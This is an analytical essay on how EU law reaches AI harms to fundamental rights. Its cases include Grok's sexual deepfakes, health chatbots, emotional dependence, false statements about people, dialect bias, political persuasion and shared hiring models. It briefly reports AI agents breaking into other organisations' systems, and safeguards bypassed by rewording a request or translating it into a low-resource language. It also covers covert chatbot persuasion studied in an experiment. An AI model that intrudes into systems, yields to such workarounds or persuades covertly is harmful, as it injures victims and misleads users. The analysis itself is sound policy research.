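On paper, the EU AI Act's definition of systemic risk includes negative effects on fundamental rights. The Future of Life Institute's *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* quotes this definition from Article 3(65). Recital 110, reprinted in Hannes Snellman's *General-purpose AI models*, mentions harmful bias, discrimination and harm to privacy.

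But the definition also requires the risk to be "specific to" the capabilities of the most advanced models. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) sets out three readings. A strict reading would exclude any type of risk that older models also pose, even help with cyberattacks. A loose reading would include almost everything that advanced models do, including inventing facts. The paper accepts, with reservations, a middle reading that requires the risk to be significantly greater in the most advanced models, because this reading best fits the Commission's guidelines.

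Under the middle reading, an old harm can stop counting as a systemic risk as models improve. Suppose an older model gives stereotyped answers to 4% of questions and its successor to 3%, but the successor has ten times as many users. The successor will produce seven and a half times as many stereotyped answers, even though the risk per answer has fallen. The paper still counts large-scale discrimination as a systemic risk, partly because the most advanced models are so widely used and partly because hidden bias has grown with size in some model families. It leaves only a "narrow road" for including false statements, which become rarer as models advance.

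A systemic risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market. The paper argues that the market includes the rights that shape it, so a serious effect on rights should be enough. A developer could reply that the definition mentions the market separately, so an effect on rights alone is not enough.

The code of practice repeats the ambiguity. It tells companies to consider risks to mental health, non-discrimination and privacy, among others, when they look for systemic risks. However, it names only four risks that every company must treat as systemic: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. A company could therefore consider discrimination, decide that its model is no worse than earlier ones, and go no further. The drafters themselves took the view that the duties apply only to risks specific to the most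 capable models, and asked the Commission to confirm this. Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, argues that the Act turns uncertainty about systemic risk into a flexible legal category instead of resolving it.

Early enforcement has concentrated on security. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for developers of models with systemic risk (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The requests deal with security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). Euronews had reported that OpenAI and Anthropic received requests after their AI agents broke into other organisations' systems. In September a Commission spokesman said the Commission could recall a model in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU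 droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). These priorities are sensible after the break-ins, but they mean that nobody yet knows how the Office would handle a risk to rights.

### How the law closed the gap on sexual deepfakes

In late 2025 and early 2026, users of the social network X could ask Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress people in photographs. According to Privacy International's *Collateral Damage*, the victims included women, celebrities, politicians and reportedly minors, and users often worked from ordinary pictures posted online. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) refers to at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, an estimate that the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, extrapolated from a sample.

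The victims were identifiable and had rights to privacy and to their own image. Several authorities began to investigate within weeks.

| Authority | Law | What it could examine | First step in 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ofcom, the UK communications regulator | Online Safety Act | Did X protect UK users from illegal content? | Investigation, 12 January |
| European Commission | Digital Services Act | Did X assess and reduce the risks before it added Grok's functions? | Formal proceedings, 26 January |
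| Information Commissioner's Office, UK | Data protection law | Did X and xAI use people's data lawfully? | Investigation, 3 February |
| Paris prosecutors | Criminal law | Did anyone commit an offence? | Search of X's offices, 3 February |
| Data Protection Commission, Ireland | GDPR | Did X use the data of people in the EU lawfully? | Inquiry, 17 February |

No market surveillance authority appears in the table, because the AI Act gave it almost nothing to enforce. Grok did what its users asked, so it didn't fail a stated purpose, and image editing was not a high-risk use. The Act's transparency rules had not yet taken effect, and a picture of an undressed woman would have complied with them if it was labelled.

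X restricted the function in January, but IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported in June that explicit images were still there. In October, Ofcom (2026) was still giving updates on its investigation.

Under the ban that took effect on 2 December 2026, even an ordinary image generator can break the law if it lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards, so a market surveillance authority can act without a victim. Cooley notes that the ban does not exempt systems already on the market.

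Suppose an image generator refuses to remove a woman's clothes but reliably does so when the user rewords the request. The provider has to anticipate such workarounds and fix them when someone reports them. If the user instead downloads an open model and retrains it on pornography, that is a significant technical modification, and the original provider has not broken the ban. Users break the ban only if they use a system for the purpose of making such images.

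An authority can test safeguards by trying many prompts and counting the failures, but the law sets no acceptable failure rate. If one in 10,000 attempts got past the safeguards, a million attempts a day would produce 100 images that should have been blocked. Under the recitals, safeguards should match the state of the art, so the acceptable failure rate should fall as the technology improves.

The ban also doesn't cover some of the images on X. Many showed women in bikinis or underwear, and the recitals exclude realistic, partly nude pictures that don't reveal intimate parts. A woman in such a picture would have to rely on data protection law or her national right to her own image. The AI Office would enforce the ban against Grok because of the links between Grok, its model and X. But the recitals make X's risk assessment under the Digital Services Act the starting point, so the Office may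 wait for colleagues who have been working on the case since January.

Lawmakers could write this ban because an official can recognise the harm by looking at a picture. The harm from bad advice or a slightly biased answer is much harder to recognise.

### Health advice from general chatbots

In January 2026 OpenAI said that more than 230 million people a week asked ChatGPT about health and wellness. It also launched a health service, initially unavailable in the EU and the UK, which it said was not intended for diagnosis or treatment. Such wording helps keep a chatbot outside medical device law, even if many patients use it as a doctor.

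In a randomised study published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026, Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of medical problems and asked them what was probably wrong and what to do. Some participants used a language model, and the others used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine. When the researchers gave the descriptions directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People using the models did so in under 35% of cases, no better than the comparison group. Participants often left out important details or didn't follow the model's suggestions. The models dated from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details, but a developer that tests only the model would miss this problem.

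No EU authority can require a chatbot to be tested with real users if it is neither a medical device nor high-risk. A consumer authority can require clearer warnings, as Italy's did with DeepSeek. The AI Office could argue that bad advice to millions of people is a risk to public health, but older models give worse advice, so it is hard to describe the risk as specific to advanced models.

An injured user may have a better chance in court. Under the new Product Liability Directive, a court has to consider how people can reasonably be expected to use a product, and OpenAI's own figures would make it hard to argue that health questions are unexpected. The user would still have to prove that she would have acted differently on better advice, which is difficult if she left many of her symptoms out of the conversation.

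### Emotional dependence and self-harm

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations containing explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users at the time, that was about 1.2 million people. The figure doesn't show that ChatGPT made anyone's condition worse, since people already in distress look for someone to talk to.

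Researchers at OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab tried to measure how chatbot use affected 981 people over four weeks in early 2025. Participants who chose to spend more time with the chatbot reported more loneliness and emotional dependence. But the researchers randomly assigned only the type of conversation, not the time spent, so lonely people may have talked more. An authority trying to prove harm in a particular case would have the same difficulty telling cause from effect.

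In the United States, the mother of a 14-year-old boy who died by suicide after becoming attached to a Character.AI chatbot sued the company. In May 2025 a federal judge allowed product liability claims about the app's design to proceed, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026. The parents of a 16-year-old sued OpenAI in August 2025 over their son's suicide. Since January 2026, California has required operators of companion chatbots to have a protocol for suicidal users, and users injured by a violation can sue. California regulates companion chatbots as a product category, much as the EU regulates toys.

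The closest EU equivalent is the AI Act's ban on systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation, in ways that distort their behaviour and are reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The Commission's 2025 guidelines on the banned practices mention a companion app that makes users emotionally dependent. An authority wouldn't have to show that the company intended to distort users' behaviour, because the effect can be enough. But loneliness is not on the list, so a lonely adult with a good job might not be covered. A separate ban on manipulative techniques isn't limited to listed vulnerabilities, but the authority would have to identify the technique, and a friendly tone is unlikely to qualify.

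Rights bodies can address only a small part of the problem. Italy's data protection authority could fine Replika's developer only for breaking data protection law, and a version of Replika that complied with that law could still encourage an adult to give up her friends.

### False statements about real people

In 2025 the privacy group noyb complained to Norway's data protection authority after a man asked ChatGPT about himself and got the false answer that he had murdered two of his children and was serving 21 years in prison. The answer also included correct details, such as his home town and the number and sex of his children.

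The GDPR requires personal data to be accurate, and this covers what a chatbot says about an identifiable person. A warning that chatbots make mistakes may not meet this requirement. In May 2024 a task force of the EU's data protection authorities concluded that such warnings help users but don't satisfy the accuracy principle. Someone a chatbot misdescribes can demand a correction and claim compensation for distress.

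The main weakness is the remedy, because a developer can't find and delete a false statement about someone in a model as it could in a database. It can block answers about that person, which may also suppress true information, or connect the model to web search. Either way, the correction helps one person at a time, and people learn they need it only if they happen to ask the model about themselves or hear from someone who did.

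The GDPR protects people but not organisations. When Grok generated a false claim that the German campaign group Campact received taxpayers' money, Campact relied on national law, and a Hamburg court ordered xAI in September 2025 to stop repeating the claim.

A product safety regulator has much weaker legal grounds to act. Accuracy duties apply only to high-risk systems, and *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* notes that many typical chatbots fall outside that category. In the paper's assessment, a false accusation like the one in Norway would also be unlikely to count as a systemic risk if such cases stayed exceptional.

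### Worse answers in some languages and dialects

In a 2024 *Nature* paper, Hofmann and colleagues gave language models statements in African American English and standard American English, and asked the models to judge the speakers. The models assigned less prestigious jobs to speakers of African American English. In hypothetical criminal cases, they convicted those speakers about 69% of the time, against 62% for speakers of standard American English. When asked directly about Black people, the models gave much more positive answers. Training with human feedback had reduced the open stereotypes but not the hidden ones, so a developer that tests only with direct questions would find little of this bias.

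*Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (Bui et al., 2025) reports a similar pattern in Germany, where models linked dialect speakers to negative traits. Someone who writes in Bavarian dialect will have trouble using EU equality law, because regional origin within a country isn't a protected ground. Language isn't one either, though disadvantaging speakers of a minority's language can be indirect discrimination by ethnic origin. The Court of Justice held in *Jyske Finans* (2017) that a person's country of birth alone doesn't determine her ethnic origin, so a single clue such as written dialect may not be enough to establish it.

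If a bank's chatbot misunderstands customers who write in Romani-influenced Bulgarian, the bank gives them worse service, and an equality body can act. If those customers use the same model privately, they would have to show that a poor answer is a disadvantage in the legal sense. A stereotyped story about Roma is harder still to challenge, since the model may produce it for every user. Xenidis expects that chatbots in public administration will probably be less harmful than fraud detection systems. That ranking is fair for single conversations, but less so when a chatbot is the only way to reach an office.

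Safeguards can also be weaker in some languages. In 2023, Yong and colleagues found that GPT-4 answered 79% of harmful requests translated into languages with little training data, such as Zulu, but under 1% of those in English. OpenAI has since replaced GPT-4, but an authority in Malta or Ireland would be wise to test in Maltese or Irish rather than rely on the developer's English results.

### Political persuasion

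*AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., June 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. AI can therefore influence what people do with their money as well as what they say.

Hidden persuasion seems to work far less well than open persuasion. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, November 2026) reports an experiment with 3,160 people in which a chatbot covertly argued against users' views on an economic policy whenever it came up. After eight weeks, opinion had moved by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 after a single openly persuasive conversation.

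EU law mostly addresses covert manipulation, which is less effective than open persuasion. The AI Act bans techniques that work below people's awareness or are purposefully manipulative or deceptive, but only if they are reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The code of practice requires developers to assess harmful manipulation, particularly where people can't detect it. Openly arguing for a policy is lawful, and freedom of expression is a good reason to keep it lawful. But a developer that secretly adjusted which policies its chatbot argued for would combine the effectiveness of open persuasion with a hidden motive. Each user would know that the chatbot was trying to persuade her, but not that it was trying to persuade ten million others in the same direction.

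If a general-purpose chatbot's political slant shifts its users' views, nobody can point to a victim, because a person who changes her mind after a good argument has suffered no injury that a court would recognise. Annex III of the AI Act classes systems intended to influence elections as high-risk, but a general chatbot has no such purpose. The EU's regulation on political advertising requires labels on paid messages, so it doesn't cover a chatbot's own slant. Data protection law applies if the chatbot records a user's political opinions to tailor its arguments. The AI Office is the best-placed authority, since it can inspect the model directly and manipulation is one of the four risks that the code of practice always treats as systemic. It can order changes to the model, but it has no remedy for the people whom the chatbot persuaded.

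### Small effects that add up across deployers

Suppose 500 employers each use software built on the same model to shortlist from 200 applicants, half of whom belong to an ethnic minority. The software shortlists 30% of majority applicants and 27% of minority applicants.

| | Majority shortlisted | Minority shortlisted | Could chance explain the gap? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One employer | 30 of 100 | 27 of 100 | Easily |
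| All 500 employers | 15,000 of 50,000 | 13,500 of 50,000 | No |

An equality body looking at any one employer would find nothing, although 1,500 minority applicants across the 500 employers have missed a shortlist. If all 500 bought the same product, its provider could find the gap by testing on enough people, and from December 2027 the AI Act will require the provider to look for bias. If the employers use 50 products from 50 companies, each provider tests separately, and none has a reason to combine its results with a competitor's.

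Some managers will paste CVs into a general chatbot. Under Article 25 of the AI Act, a deployer that uses a general system for a high-risk purpose becomes its provider, with all a provider's duties. Few managers would realise this. The July amendment frees the chatbot's developer from helping them if the developer has clearly stated that people must not turn its product into a high-risk system.

A shared model can also lead many employers to reject the same person. If ten employers each shortlist a quarter of applicants and judge independently, an average applicant has about a 6% chance of being rejected by all ten. If all ten rely on identical rankings, the chance is 75%. The real figure will be somewhere in between, because employers use different settings. *Picking on the Same Person?* (Bommasani and colleagues, 2022) found that systems built from the same training data tend to fail the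 same individuals more consistently. If the rejections have nothing to do with a protected ground, the person has no discrimination claim against anyone, and every employer may have acted lawfully.

The AI Office could in principle measure such gaps in the model itself, before employers' settings hide them, but neither Article 55 nor the code of practice clearly requires developers to measure them.

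### Whether platform and consumer law fill the gaps

Vergnolle asks whether Europe needs more AI rules or should enforce those it has. There is a strong case for enforcement. The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms and search engines to assess risks to fundamental rights, elections, minors and mental health. This duty isn't limited to the most advanced technology and doesn't require an effect on the market, so it avoids both main problems with systemic risk under the AI Act. Consumer law covers chatbots of any size, and Italy has shown that it can work in months.

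The Grok case supports this view. Criminal law, data protection law and the Digital Services Act already applied to X in January, and explicit images were still on the platform in June. In December, more than ten months after the Commission opened its proceedings, Vergnolle was still calling the case a "critical stress test". The Commission took about two years to fine X €120 million for breaking the Digital Services Act's transparency rules, and the United States is backing Elon Musk's effort to overturn the fine, according to Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*. A new ban won't help much if the AI Office enforces it that slowly.

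Better enforcement can't help where no rule applies. The Digital Services Act covers a model only if it is part of a platform or search engine, so it misses employers' software and most separate chatbot apps. Consumer law offers little to a job applicant who has never used the chatbot. Under recital 118 of the AI Act, a platform that manages its risks under the Digital Services Act is presumed to meet the AI Act's corresponding duties for its built-in models, unless significant new risks emerge. If officials applying one law rely on an assessment under the other, a risk that arises only from combining a model with a platform could be missed under both.

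Slow enforcement was therefore the main problem with sexual deepfakes on X, and it is much of the problem with false statements, because the relevant rights already exist. Dependence and health advice need clearer rules as well as faster enforcement. More inspectors would do little about small shared effects until someone has a duty to measure those effects. The table shows the position in December 2026, assuming authorities use their existing powers.

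| Harm | Failure against a stated purpose | Identifiable person | Right that applies | Competent authority | Remedy | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sexual deepfakes | Not needed; missing safeguards are a breach | Yes | Privacy, data protection, own image | AI Office or market surveillance authority; data protection authority | Removal, compensation | Reached, except images that reveal no intimate parts |
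| False statements about a person | Rarely | Yes, if she finds out | Data protection, reputation | Data protection authority | Blocking, compensation | Partly reached |
| Health advice | No, if the provider disclaims medical use | Sometimes | None specific to bad advice | Consumer authority, for misleading claims | Product liability, if she can prove the cause | Partly reached |
| Emotional dependence and self-harm | Rarely | Often | Mostly data protection | AI Office or market surveillance authority, if a ban applies | Product liability for recognised illness or death | Partly reached |
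| Worse service from a business that uses the model | Sometimes | Often | Equality, if a protected ground applies | Equality body | Depends on national law | Partly reached |
| Stereotyped answers in private conversation | No | Rarely | Uncertain | Uncertain | None in practice | Unreached |
| Political persuasion | No | No | Hard to apply | AI Office, for the most advanced models | None for individuals | Partly reached |
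| Small effects across deployers | No | Rarely | Equality, but the evidence is scattered | None with a clear duty to combine the evidence | None in practice | Unreached |
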